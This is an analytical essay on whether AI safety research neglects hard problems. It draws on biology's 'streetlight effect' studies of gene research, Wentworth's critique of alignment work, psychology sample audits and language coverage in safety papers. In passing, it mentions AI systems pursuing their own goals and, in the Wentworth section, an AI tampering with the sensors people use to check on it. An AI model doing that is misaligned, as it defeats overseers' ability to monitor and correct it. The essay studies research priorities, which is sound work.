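For multi-agent safety, the answer changes with almost every measure. All five of its areas rank in the top 18 of the expert survey, and nine of the 40 agent benchmarks test it, but only 1.9% of the tracker's papers are about it. The MIT survey includes it among its 24 risks but not among the five rated most severe.

How important misalignment seems depends heavily on how far ahead the raters look. The MIT experts did not place AI systems pursuing their own goals among the five most severe risks for 2025 to 2030, and they judged other risks more likely to remain catastrophic after cost-effective precautions. Someone who accepts that ranking could argue that alignment training, the subject of a fifth of the tracker's papers, already gets plenty of attention. But most of the 13 theoretical problems concern misaligned AI systems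 much more capable than people. For someone who expects such systems, whether in 2029 or 2040, a five-year estimate of severity leaves out most of what matters.

Interpretability is the hardest case because it is a method, and most of the yardsticks list risks or problems. It would take on much of the importance of deception if looking inside a model turned out to be the only reliable way to detect deception, but very little if simpler tests worked just as well. MIT does include a lack of interpretability among its risks, but a rating of the harm from opaque models doesn't measure how much interpretability research would reduce the other 23 risks.

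Only O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to rate interpretability research directly. Seven people rated the importance of its best-known branch, feature and circuit analysis. Their average rating was low, at 3.43, but they disagreed sharply, with a variance of 2.95. Only two sets of seven ratings fit those figures: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. In both sets, most raters thought the work was important, the rest thought it wasn't, and nobody was neutral.

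## Is ease of study the cause of the skew?

Even when attention doesn't match importance, ease of study may not be the cause. Biologists have tried to isolate the effect of ease in three ways. They have tested how well a gene's properties predict the attention it gets, looked for the stage of research at which obscure genes drop out, and observed what happens when some genes become easier to study than others.

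### Predicting attention from a gene's properties

Stoeger and colleagues gathered 430 features of human genes, some calculated from the genes' sequences and others measured in earlier genome-wide experiments. They had all 430 features for 12,948 genes. They trained a model, which combines many small decision trees, on 90% of these genes and used it to predict the number of publications on each gene in the other 10%. They repeated this with at least 400 random splits. Testing on unseen genes matters because a model with 430 features can easily fit chance patterns in its training data. The predicted and actual numbers of publications had a rank correlation of 0.64, so the features account for about 40% of the variation in rank.

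Fifteen of the features alone predict nearly as well as the full set, giving a correlation of 0.61. They describe how much RNA or protein the gene produces, how long the gene is, the protein's charge and how strongly it repels water, whether the protein carries a signal that directs it into the cell's export machinery, and how well people or cells tolerate mutations in the gene. Biologists had suspected that all 15 affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. For example, an abundant protein is easier to detect and purify.

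The correlation rises to 0.75 when the predictions also use the year of the first paper on each gene, and to 0.87 with the number of papers on related genes in other organisms. The number of those papers could also reflect ease of study, because a group that already works on the mouse version of a gene has a head start on the human version. But whatever makes a human gene interesting probably makes its mouse counterpart interesting too, and some people study the mouse gene because of the human one. The better prediction is therefore weaker evidence about what causes the skew.

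The 15 features have a similar problem. Four of them measure sensitivity to mutation, which is a sign of importance. But sensitivity also makes a gene convenient to study, because disabling the gene has an obvious effect. Abundance is ambiguous too, since a protein that every tissue makes in large amounts may well do something essential.

How much damage this does to the causal reading depends on how closely ease and importance go together. The partial correlation measures the relationship between ease (E) and attention (A) when importance (I) is held constant:

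r = (r_EA − r_EI × r_IA) / √((1 − r_EI²)(1 − r_IA²))

Suppose ease and importance each have a correlation of 0.6 with attention. If ease and importance have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the partial correlation between ease and attention, controlling for importance, is 0.43. If they have a correlation of 0.9, the partial correlation drops to 0.17, and ease explains little of the variation in attention that importance leaves unexplained.

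Stoeger and colleagues come closest to such a test with NIH funding. Their model predicted funding per gene with a correlation of 0.70. Adding 3,176 features describing known links between genes and diseases raised it only to 0.73, and the disease links alone gave 0.43. Medical relevance, as the databases record it, therefore adds little to a prediction based on the gene's properties and history. The databases draw on published research, which should make disease links look like better predictors of funding than they are. The result supports ease and history over importance as explanations for funding, though a gene can matter for reasons that no disease database lists.

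How easy a gene was to study in the past may also explain more of the skew than how easy it is to study today. About 27% of genes have never had a full publication devoted to them, but data that could help someone plan an experiment already exist for 83% of these. Stoeger and colleagues also found genes, such as IPO9 and ANKRD52, that look important and easy to study with current methods but that biologists still mostly ignore. How hard a gene was to study in the 1980s may have determined who got trained, which tools they made and what their students went on to study. If so, making the neglected genes easier to study would not be enough to change the pattern.

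### Where obscure genes disappear

Genome-wide experiments measure obscure and famous genes alike, so Richardson and colleagues used them in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* to find the stage at which obscure genes drop out. For four kinds of experiment, they listed the "hits", the genes for which the experiment found a significant effect. They then checked which hits appeared in the title or abstract of the paper reporting the experiment, and which appeared in the titles or abstracts of later papers that cited it.

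| Experiment | Papers | Hits | Hits named in title or abstract | Hits named by citing papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISPR screens, which disable genes to see what changes | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) | 19 (0.2%) |
| Transcriptomics, which measures gene activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) | 692 (3.8%) |
| Affinity purification, which finds proteins that bind together | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) | 407 (5.1%) |
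| Genome-wide association studies | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) | 319 (30.6%) |

An abstract can't list 18,295 genes, so the size of the drop matters little compared with which genes it names. The 18,295 hits from transcriptomics had previously received about as much attention as human genes in general, while the 161 named genes were much better known. Average attention is expected for the transcriptomics hits, because they include nearly all protein-coding genes. But the CRISPR hits, which include fewer than half of those genes, had also received about average attention, and the 18 named genes were again better known.

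Richardson and colleagues checked whether the named genes were well studied because these papers had named them. They counted only literature from before 2003, and the pattern held for every kind of experiment except CRISPR screens. In association studies, though, much of the skew was there before anyone wrote up the results. The median hit was already better studied than 75% of genes, and the median named hit was better studied than 85%.

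Papers that cited these experiments also focused mostly on well-known genes. Richardson and colleagues can't tell at which step between the experiment and the published paper the obscure genes are lost. They don't know, for example, whether researchers tried to follow up on an obscure gene and failed, or never tried.

Richardson and colleagues also tested 45 factors that other researchers had proposed as reasons for neglect, and 33 were associated with which hits got named in at least one kind of experiment. The best yes-or-no predictor was whether laboratories could order a plasmid, a ready-made ring of DNA carrying the gene, from the Addgene catalogue. Having a plasmid makes a gene easier to study, but laboratories also make plasmids for the genes they already study, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge, so the plasmid may be a result of attention instead of its cause.

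The evidence is against one rival explanation, that researchers avoid obscure genes because papers on them earn fewer citations. Since 2001, such papers have tended to earn more. For genome-wide experiments, a gene's popularity made no significant difference to citations. These figures cover only published papers, so they leave out students who spend years on an unknown protein and have nothing to publish.

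COVID-19 was a chance to observe which genes researchers choose to study when a disease is new. Stoeger and Amaral (2020), in *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, examined 10,395 research papers published up to mid-October 2020. By then, four genome-wide studies had implicated human genes in the infection, from 41 genes in a CRISPR screen to 1,726 whose activity changed in patients' lungs. Depending on the study, 56% to 71% of the implicated genes did not appear in any of the papers. The genes that did appear were mostly ones biologists had studied heavily before the pandemic, while the ignored genes had received about as much earlier attention as a random gene.

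The evidence of importance had some influence, since 29% to 44% of the implicated genes had appeared in the COVID-19 papers, compared with 19% of all human genes. But it can't explain how heavily researchers concentrated on a few genes. The first 100 genes to appear in the papers were only 29% more likely than the others to be implicated by one of the four studies, but received about 31 times the attention.

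Ease of study probably contributed to the skew. In three of the four studies, antibodies for detecting a gene's protein were less often available for the ignored genes, and nobody can produce a new antibody in a few days. In an emergency, though, using existing antibodies and drugs may be the best choice. A gene can also appear in a paper without having been investigated. For example, the second most common gene in the COVID-19 papers encodes C-reactive protein, a standard blood marker of inflammation. The papers cover less than a year, which is short for a research project.

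### When a gene becomes easier to study

A change in how easy a gene is to study is better evidence than a difference in ease between genes, because each gene can be compared with itself. In *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*, Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011) looked at the 48 human nuclear receptors, proteins that switch genes on or off in response to hormones and similar molecules. The same six researchers also made their case in *Nature*, in "Too many roads not taken".

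Biologists discovered about 30 of these receptors in the mid-1990s, without knowing what they did. All looked like promising drug targets. Drug companies tried to make a chemical probe (a small molecule that activates or blocks a receptor) for each one, but succeeded with only some. By 2009, each of the 19 most cited receptors had a high-quality probe that anyone could buy, compared with two of the other 29. Publications on a receptor also tended to increase after its probe came out.

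Genetic links to disease had attracted the early interest, but over the longer term the availability of probes seemed to matter more. Isserlin and colleagues knew of nothing else that connected the eight receptors whose popularity had grown most. They concede that they can't separate causation from correlation. Unpopular receptors often had probes too, but these were poor or no supplier sold them. Suppliers stock what customers want, so popularity could have made the probes available.

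The same paper shows that evidence of importance can also redirect attention. Among the 518 human protein kinases, a family of enzymes, the 50 most popular in 2002 had 84% of the publications up to that year and still had 74% in 2009. Three little-studied kinases became widely studied in between, and all three had been found to have genetic links to human disease. Isserlin and colleagues think biologists will build tools for an obscure protein if it has a link to a major disease, a predicted function and good prospects as a drug target, but seldom otherwise.

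*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) goes further by testing a model in an experiment. In the model, each member of a group picks one of several projects, everyone learns what the chosen projects were worth, and everyone picks again. Members keep what they earn in both rounds, and any number of them can pick the same project without reducing its value.

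As an invented example of how information can hurt, suppose there are five projects, each with a 60% chance of being worth 0, a 30% chance of being worth 3 and a 10% chance of being worth 10. With no information, the group spreads out and tries all five. It finds a project worth 10 with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and each member earns about 7.5 on average over the two rounds.

Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 3. Someone who picks it twice earns 6. Someone who explores earns 1.9 on average in the first round. In the second, she takes a 10 if she found one and the known 3 if she didn't, which averages 3.7. Her total is 5.6, so the safe project is the better choice. Everyone sensibly chooses it for the same reason, so nobody finds a 10 and they all earn less than if they had known nothing.

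Human players behaved much as the model predicts. When Hoelzemann and colleagues revealed a project of medium value, groups earned 5% less than groups with no information and were 56% less likely to find the best outcome. Revealing a poor project made no significant difference, and revealing the best one helped. The effect shrank when players who picked the same project had to compete for its rewards.

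To check whether this happens in science, Hoelzemann and colleagues examined the search for genes behind 3,864 diseases from 1980 to 2019. Diseases for which researchers had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough afterwards than diseases for which they had found only unpromising ones. This gap could also arise because some diseases have no single decisive gene to find. The result held up when the team accounted for this using genes that humans share with mice. These genes are cheaper to study, so biologists tend to study them first, and whether they matter for a given disease is partly luck.

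That solution assumes that having a mouse version of a gene affects later breakthroughs only through early findings, but mice remain useful for decades. The team also identified breakthroughs using a score for the strength of the published evidence, and that score may partly reflect how much people published. The laboratory result is less open to these problems, but it concerns a slightly different cause. The players chose the known project because its value was certain, not because it was easy to study. In genetics, ease and certainty go together because cheap experiments produce the early data that later researchers follow.

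### The charge against alignment research

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) accuses most people in AI safety of a streetlight effect. He says they work on problems because the problems are easy, instead of on ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. He takes this as given, refers readers to earlier essays for the arguments, and concentrates on why it happens.

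His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, finds out why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge them. He gets some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. His results are easy to see, even though it is hard to measure whether they make AI safer. When this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those are the right ones.

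Wentworth adds that people flinch away from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns to an easier problem, then finds a reason why it is useful. Wentworth also suspects AI companies of adopting whichever theory of alignment lets them keep racing, and he blames recruitment through university clubs for bringing in people without the technical background to make progress. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc.

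The selection story doesn't require anyone to be foolish, and the wider pattern might not either. In Hoelzemann and colleagues' model, a research direction with modest but dependable results can keep a whole field of sensible people working on it. Neither argument shows that this has happened in alignment.

### Is the easy work also the right work?

Wentworth's critics mainly dispute his claim that the field is streetlighting, rather than his explanation of how it happens. A later review of the post argues that much of what he calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". If Alice correctly sees that she can't make progress on a problem, a well-run field would move her to one where she can. Wentworth allows that the easy problems could be the right ones even if his selection model is correct. But he answers that some people, especially physicists, do see ways to approach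 the hard problems, so Alice's failure shows only that the field recruited the wrong person. He supports this with his own experience and the example of ILIAD, a theory conference, but gives no count of problems solved.

Leo Gao, another researcher, replied that most work in any field is bad and that a few people do good work anyway. He compared Wentworth's complaint with the long-held view that neural networks only imitated language on the surface. Critics saw scaling them as a distraction from the real problem, but it turned out to be a large part of the answer. Wentworth countered that the trouble in alignment is that the bad work is what spreads, not how much of it there is.

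In the same exchange, Wentworth made an exception for interpretability. He said that it suffers much less from these pressures and might be on track to solve the core problems if we had about ten times as long as we seem to have. Interpretability is the largest topic in both conference counts, so even by Wentworth's account, the field's largest skew is not a clear case of the streetlight effect. His criticism applies mostly to practical work on current models, such as alignment training and red-teaming.

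Other commenters doubted that anyone knows which problems are the hard ones. Theorists' lists of them disagree, so a researcher who sticks to a hard problem may have picked the wrong one. One commenter guessed that this kind of stubbornness had done as much harm in alignment as streetlighting. Another argued that the theory Wentworth favours went wrong because it had too little contact with real systems. Also, if very powerful AI is only a few years away, an approach that needs 20 years has a low marginal return, however deep the problem it addresses.

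A commenter from MATS, a research-training programme, said that only about 20% of its recent participants had been undergraduates, which counts against Wentworth's account of recruitment, at least for that programme. There is less evidence about his claim that researchers flinch. One supporter said that people used to admit openly that they had given up on the real problems to earn a living. Another reported having met 100 to 200 people in AI safety, most of whom did "comfortable" work. Both supporters already agreed with him and were giving their impressions, and nobody has made a systematic count.

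### Measuring ease in AI safety

To test the claim as biologists tested theirs, an auditor would first need to measure how easy a topic is to study. Possible measures are whether researchers can study it on open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), whether a benchmark already exists, and how much computing a typical paper needs.

None of these is enough alone. Agent foundations needs almost no computing, so by that measure it would be among the easiest topics, but few of the tracker's papers are about it. It is hard in a different way, because nobody can quickly tell whether a piece of theory will lead to anything useful. Red-teaming researchers can tell sooner, since an attack on a model usually either works or fails. Wentworth's notion of ease may be closer to how soon a researcher finds out whether an idea worked than to the cost of computing.

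Benchmarks have the same weakness as plasmids, because people build them for topics they already care about. The auditor should therefore measure ease at the start of a period and use it to predict later growth in papers. The people who rate topics for ease shouldn't know the paper counts, or they may call a topic easy because many people work on it.

The biggest limitation is the number of topics. Stoeger and colleagues could use 430 features because they had thousands of genes. If an auditor tried to explain attention with k features that had nothing to do with it, an ordinary regression on n topics would still appear to explain a share of the variation that averages:

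k / (n − 1)

For 15 useless features and the tracker's 17 topics, that is 15/16, or 94%. With one useless feature it is 6%, and with two it is 13%. Testing the model on unseen topics would expose the error, but holding out a tenth of the 17 topics would leave fewer than two to test on.

With 17 topics, even a single feature would need a strong true correlation, about 0.63, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% level. With the 105 research areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, the correlation would need to be only 0.27. But the conference counts don't sort papers into those areas, and neighbouring areas share methods and researchers, so they provide less independent evidence than 105 separate topics would.

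An auditor could therefore test at most two predictors. The sensible choice is a single ease score, fixed in advance, with the experts' importance ratings as a control. Testing three measures of ease separately and reporting the best result would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. Today, even the two-predictor test would have to rely on the nine tracker topics that have a reasonable match in the survey.

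A change in how easy a topic is to study would make a stronger test, as it does for nuclear receptors. Suppose a company releases the weights of a good model for commercial reasons. That helps researchers who need to look inside a model more than those who only need to send it questions. If papers on topics that require looking inside a model then tripled while papers on topics that only require questioning one doubled, the release might have increased the first group by a factor of 1.5. The auditor would have to check that both groups were growing at the same rate before the release. The auditor would also have to compare numbers of papers instead of shares, because a rise in one topic's share lowers the others.

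### Following problems from agenda to publication

The dropout method suits alignment better, because the auditor can follow individual problems instead of broad topics. Researchers regularly publish agendas that list open problems. An auditor could take every problem from the agendas of a given year, have people rate how easy each one is, and find out what became of it. These are invented results for 100 problems, with the percentage that survived each step:

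| Stage | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Appears on a published agenda | 50 | 50 |
| Somebody starts work on it | 40 (80%) | 20 (40%) |
| A preprint or report comes out | 30 (75%) | 8 (40%) |
| A conference accepts a paper on it | 15 (50%) | 4 (50%) |

Of the 19 problems that reach a conference, 15 are easy. The reviewers in this example don't seem to be at fault, because they accept the same proportion of each kind. But with only eight hard problems left by then, the true acceptance rate for hard problems could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The hard problems are lost earlier. They should disappear before anyone starts on them if Carol's flinch is common, and between the start and the preprint if Alice's experience is common. We can't tell which is happening from a count of conference papers, and the remedies differ. Longer grants might help Alice but would do nothing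 for someone who never begins.

The start is the hardest stage to observe because people who get nowhere rarely write about it. Grant records and the project lists of training programmes would identify some of them. The agendas also leave out any problem their writers found too hard to state.

Even clear evidence that researchers drop hard problems more often than easy ones wouldn't show that they were wrong to do so. To test that, someone would have to see what happens when similar researchers get the time and money to continue. A funder with more good applications than money could choose a set of hard problems, randomly select some for three years of support, and later compare their progress with that of the rest. Richardson and colleagues suggest a similar trial for genes, in which published papers would name randomly chosen hits in their abstracts.

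## Whom or what do the studies sample?

A sample-diversity audit measures how much a field relies on unrepresentative subjects. A field could have this problem even if it divided its effort perfectly among its topics. In the 1940s, psychologists studying how animals learn mostly tested rats. Psychologists studying how people think have mostly tested Americans, many of them students.

### How an audit works

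The auditor chooses some journals and a range of years, then records whom or what each study tested. The auditor then identifies the population the authors draw conclusions about, such as all animals or all people, and compares it with the samples. Repeating the count later, with the same journals and rules, shows whether the field has changed.

Identifying the population is the hardest step because many papers never state one. If a title says that people remember faces better than names, readers will assume the paper is about people in general, even if all the participants were students at one university. Most auditors therefore assume a single population for the whole field. That can be unfair to a particular study, since someone who studies American teenagers in order to help them has sampled the right people.

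### Rats, pigeons and mice

Frank Beach carried out the most famous early audit, of comparative psychology, which compares behaviour across species. According to Lahham (2014), in *The Journal of Comparative Psychology (JCP)*, Beach took the odd-numbered volumes of that journal and its two predecessors and recorded which animal each article was about and which of seven subjects it dealt with. He presented the results in a 1949 address, "The Snark was a Boojum", and published them the next year.

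*The Snark was a Boojum* (Macrì and Richter, 2015) reports that between 1911 and 1948, the number of articles grew while the number of species studied roughly halved. By 1948, about 70% of articles were about the Norway rat. Around 80% of the experiments dealt with learning, simple reactions or the senses, and very few with social or emotional behaviour.

Theodore Schneirla had made a similar count in 1946. The share of articles on rats rose from 19% in an older journal in 1911–1917 to 66% in the Journal of Comparative Psychology in 1938–1941. But Schneirla warned that biologists had written many of the older journal's articles, so part of the increase may reflect a change in who wrote for the journals rather than in what psychologists studied.

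The historian Donald Dewsbury later objected that counting species can't show whether a field is failing. He thought a small group of prominent researchers kept comparative psychology thriving through the 1930s and 1940s. Lahham went through every volume from 1911 to 1950 and concluded that Beach and Dewsbury were both partly right. The small group kept studying many species, while a large number of papers on how rats learn changed the field around them. Similarly, agent foundations' share of AI safety papers fell sharply although its output held steady.

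A field can also change the animal it studies most without becoming more diverse. A 2024 history post from ABAI, an association of behaviour analysts, cites a count in which roughly 60% to 75% of one leading journal's articles from 1958 to 2013 were about pigeons. *I'm Not Like the Others*, a 2025 article on the unusual subjects in the same journal, points out that Thorndike, Pavlov and Skinner each drew general principles from work on a single species (cats, dogs and rats respectively). Macrì and Richter argue that mice now hold the position in behavioural neuroscience that rats held in Beach's account.

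Laboratories deliberately make their animals alike by using inbred strains, standard cages and standard tests. This makes effects easier to detect, but a hundred experiments may then sample only one narrow set of conditions. An auditor who records only the species would miss this.

### Psychology's Americans

The best-known audit of human samples is Jeffrey Arnett's *The neglected 95%* (2008), which covers six leading journals of the American Psychological Association. *The Neglected 95% Revisited* (Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett, 2020) summarises the results and repeats the count. In 2003–2007, nearly 70% of the samples consisted only of Americans, who are about 5% of the world's population. The United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Western Europe together supplied 96% of the samples but had 12% of the world's people. In the journal on personality and social psychology, nearly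 70% of participants were college students.

For the follow-up, Thalmayer and colleagues coded 3,447 articles published in the same journals from 2014 to 2018. The American share had fallen to a little over 60%, mainly because more samples came from other English-speaking countries and Western Europe. Samples from Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, where most of the world's people live, made up only 4% to 5%.

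Thalmayer and colleagues suggest that the journals now neglect 89% of humanity, down from 95%. Much of that improvement comes from a change in what counts as represented. The earlier figure counts only the United States, while the later one counts the whole developed West. The journals became less American but hardly less Western, since the first audit would also have found only about 88% neglected by the later standard.

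All six journals belong to an American association, which would explain some of their skew toward American studies but can't explain all of it. Thalmayer and colleagues cite a 1997 comparison in which 70% of psychology's citations came from the United States, a higher share than in any of 19 other sciences (chemistry's was 37%).

Convenience is part of the explanation. According to Undark's *Psychology Still Skews Western and Affluent. Can It Be Fixed?*, psychologists who needed larger samples in the early 20th century often turned to local schoolchildren or students at their own universities. This is a streetlight effect in the choice of subjects, and it can occur even in a field that chooses its topics well.

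### When does a narrow sample matter?

A narrow sample leads to a wrong conclusion only if the results would be different outside it. Suppose the sample represents a share p of the population, the effect is eₛ for people like those in the sample, and it is eₒ for everyone else. A study that reports eₛ as the average for the whole population is wrong by:

error = (1 − p)(eₛ − eₒ)

If an effect has a size of 0.5 both in America and elsewhere, testing only Americans causes no error. If it is 0.5 in America and 0.3 elsewhere, and Americans are 5% of the population, the true average is 0.31 and the study overstates it by 0.19. An audit of samples measures p but not the difference between eₛ and eₒ.

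Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan collected evidence on that difference in 2010. They called the usual participants WEIRD, meaning people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. According to Thalmayer and colleagues, Henrich's team reviewed experiments that had compared several societies and found that Americans were often at one extreme. Among 16 groups, Americans were the most susceptible to a visual illusion that psychologists had assumed was general among adults. Among 23 groups that played games about dividing money, they were the most concerned about fairness. Henrich's team also found differences within the West, and between American students and other American adults.

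In Many Labs 2 (2018), Richard Klein and a large group of collaborators chose 28 published findings in advance and tried to reproduce each in about half of 125 samples, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the effects appeared again in the original direction. Eleven varied significantly between samples, and most of these were among the larger effects. An exploratory comparison of more and less WEIRD samples found little difference, and the size of a result depended more on which effect the team tested than on where they tested it.

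These two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Henrich and colleagues gathered already-published comparisons, and a striking cultural difference is easier to publish than a similarity. So their review shows that psychologists can't assume Americans are typical, but not how often that assumption is wrong. Many Labs 2 started from a fixed list of 28 effects, so it better indicates how often results vary, at least for effects like those. But 13 of the 28 failed to replicate overall, and an effect that exists nowhere can't vary much between cultures. The project also recruited largely through universities and online, so it did not include the small-scale farming and foraging societies that provided some of Henrich's sharpest contrasts.

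The studies also differ in what they measured. Studies of how much people offer a stranger in a game measure a level, while most of the tests in Many Labs 2 measured a difference between two conditions, such as two wordings of the same question. People in one country may offer twice as much as people in another, even if both respond in the same way to a change of wording. Anyone who applies the lesson elsewhere therefore has to say whether they expect levels or differences between conditions to carry over.

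### What safety papers use as evidence

In AI safety, models, languages, tasks and settings are the counterparts of species and nationalities. Silva provides figures for settings and evidence. The classifier that sorted papers into topics also recorded their methods and kinds of evidence. A paper could have several labels, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
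|---|---|---|
| Scores computed automatically | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Audits of a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Designing attacks | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Looking inside the model | 37.6% | 2.2% |

Only about 17 of the 2,182 safety papers drew on a system in actual use, and only about 24 drew on data from human participants, although the field aims to protect people from AI systems.

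The exact percentages are less certain than the contrast. The classifier was given only titles and abstracts, and an abstract may leave out a small user study. Silva checked several other labels against a second model's labels, but not the evidence types. The published table omits the codebook's separate label for human evaluation, so papers in which people judged a model's answers may not appear under participant data. Even if the true figures were five times higher, about 96% of safety papers would still not use deployed systems.

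Whether a paper needs to sample users depends on what it claims. Researchers studying how a network represents grammar need access to the network, not a panel of users. But a claim that a safeguard will protect the public is about people who may use a product in ways its designers didn't expect. A benchmark score supports that claim only if the benchmark resembles the way those people use the product.

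Some evidence suggests that results change outside the usual tests. Silva cites papers which found that alignment training, hate speech classifiers and methods for removing toxic language can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers published this work as ethics, so it does not count towards the safety column. An auditor who looked only at safety papers would miss some of the best evidence that those papers' samples are too narrow.

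### Languages

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis et al., 2025) audited the languages in nearly 300 publications on language model safety, published from 2020 to 2024 at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The number of papers that studied only English rose from six in 2020 to 118 in 2024, and the number of other papers rose from one to 35.

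Yong and colleagues describe this as a growing gap, and the difference did grow, from five papers to 83. But the share of papers that studied only English fell from 86% to 77%, although the first percentage means little because it is based on seven papers. Research on other languages has grown along with the field but remains far behind research on English. Even widely used languages other than English receive little attention, and researchers rarely study one on its own.

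About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never name the language they studied. Psychologists similarly leave out their participants' nationality. When an article left it out and all its authors came from one country, Thalmayer and colleagues had to assume that the participants came from there too.

The survey does not cover the general machine learning conferences, which publish a large part of safety research. The share of English-only papers could be even higher at those conferences, since most machine learning researchers are presumably less interested in other languages than linguists are. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) criticises this survey and others for lacking a formal review procedure with explicit rules for including papers, and for putting African languages into a general "low-resource" category.

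A study that counts only broad categories can miss complete gaps within them. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, checked claims of multilingual coverage one language at a time and found that many did not hold up. Neither group of African languages they studied had any native-language material on self-harm or sexual content. For example, a dataset could include 12 languages and ten kinds of harm while covering only 12 of the 120 possible combinations.

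Models may behave less safely in the languages that researchers neglect. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four widely used models and found that each gave unsafe answers more often in every other language tested than in English. *MPO* (2025) compared three models across six languages and found that they favoured safe answers less strongly in languages with fewer resources. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) also report that a large safety gap remains for languages outside a small dominant group.

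The size of the gap is harder to measure. The comparison in *MPO* uses 100 examples from an English dataset, translated with Google Translate. With 100 prompts, an attack that works 10% of the time in the test could have a true success rate of about 6% to 17%. A poor translation may also confuse a model, and a translated test contains only the dangers that somebody thought to write down in English. Still, several teams with different models and tests found differences in the same direction, so a narrow sample does cause errors about safety across languages.

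This evidence is mostly about levels, such as how often a model gives an unsafe answer. It doesn't show whether a training method that works better than another in English will also work better in Yoruba. The ranking could be the same even if both methods work worse in Yoruba.

### What ten papers can establish

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, which Navaie coded alone for five research practices. Four of the ten reported worst-case or adversarial results, nine discussed the remaining risks or limitations, one met the standard for transparency, and one reported its results completely. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim.

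Navaie regards the last result as the strongest, and argues that independent verification can't be common in the field. When an auditor finds no examples in n papers, the upper end of the 95% range that he uses is:

upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For ten papers the upper limit is 28%, so more than a quarter of alignment papers could have independent verification even if a random sample of ten contained none. The full study will have at least 30 papers, and if none of 30 had independent verification, the limit would be 11%. To lower the limit to 5%, an auditor would need to check 73 papers and find none with independent verification.

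The range also covers only random sampling error. It assumes that the ten are a random sample of the field and that the coder made no mistakes. With only one coder, nobody can tell how often a second would have disagreed. The test for verification is also biased towards finding no verification, because authors can seldom cite a replication of a result they are publishing for the first time. A fairer test would be to search for replications in later papers that cite the original.

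The mix of topics matters just as much. Navaie's sample had four papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. All the red-teaming and robustness papers reported worst-case results and none of the others did, so the 40% for the whole sample is just the share of papers he took from those two areas. If he had weighted the areas by Silva's counts for the closest topics, the figure would have been about 32%.

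Navaie calls the results indicative and does not claim that they describe the whole field. A pilot like this can test whether the coding rules work and rule out extreme claims, such as the claim that most alignment papers already cite independent verification. It can't give a useful estimate of how common any of the five practices is.

### Designing an audit of models

Silva's codebook has no field for the models researchers tested, and the choice of model may matter more than the choice of language. Abstracts often leave out the exact model, so an auditor would need to read the full papers and record at least the following.

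| Field | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer, exact name and version | Two versions with the same name can behave differently |
| Size | Number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), or "undisclosed" | Some behaviour may appear only in larger models |
| Release date | Month the model first became available | Gives the model's age when the paper comes out |
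| Access | Open weights, a public interface or access inside the company | Researchers may choose a model because it is easy to get |
| Language, task and setting | For example, single questions in English on a benchmark | A new model in an old test is still a narrow sample |
| Target | The systems the conclusion is about, in the paper's own words | Provides the population for comparison |

Two people should code the target independently before they see which models the paper tested, because a coder who knows that the model was small may read the conclusion as modest. If the target is unclear, the coders should record that instead of guessing.

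Auditors also need a rule for papers that test several models. Thalmayer and colleagues faced the same problem with countries. Counting each country once per article makes an article with six American studies and one foreign study look half foreign. Similarly, counting small and leading models once each per paper would make a paper that tests six small models and one leading model look evenly split. Auditors should count both per paper and per study, as Thalmayer and colleagues did, because one main experiment on a leading model may matter more than six brief checks on small ones.

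Suppose an auditor codes 100 papers and gets these invented results. "Frontier models" means the most capable models available when each paper comes out.

| Models tested | Conclusion covers only the models tested | Conclusion covers current frontier models | Conclusion covers future, more capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Former frontier models | 5 | 10 | 5 |
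| Current frontier models | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Only 15 papers test a current frontier model, but the sample fits the conclusions in 45. In 37 of those, the conclusions cover only the models tested. The other eight test a current frontier model and draw conclusions about such models. Another 35 papers draw conclusions about current frontier models from tests of smaller or older ones. Researchers could check those conclusions by repeating the experiments on a frontier model.

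The last 20 papers are about systems that do not exist yet, so no sample could match the target. In psychology, by contrast, researchers can study people in countries that earlier studies left out. The alignment papers need another kind of support, such as a trend across models of increasing ability or a theoretical reason to expect the result to persist.

The auditor also has to decide how to weight the models within a population. If every model counts equally, thousands of obscure variants will outweigh the few products that most people use. Weighting by number of users makes sense for everyday harms. For catastrophic risks, a powerful model that a company uses only internally may matter more than a popular chatbot, and outsiders might not know it exists.

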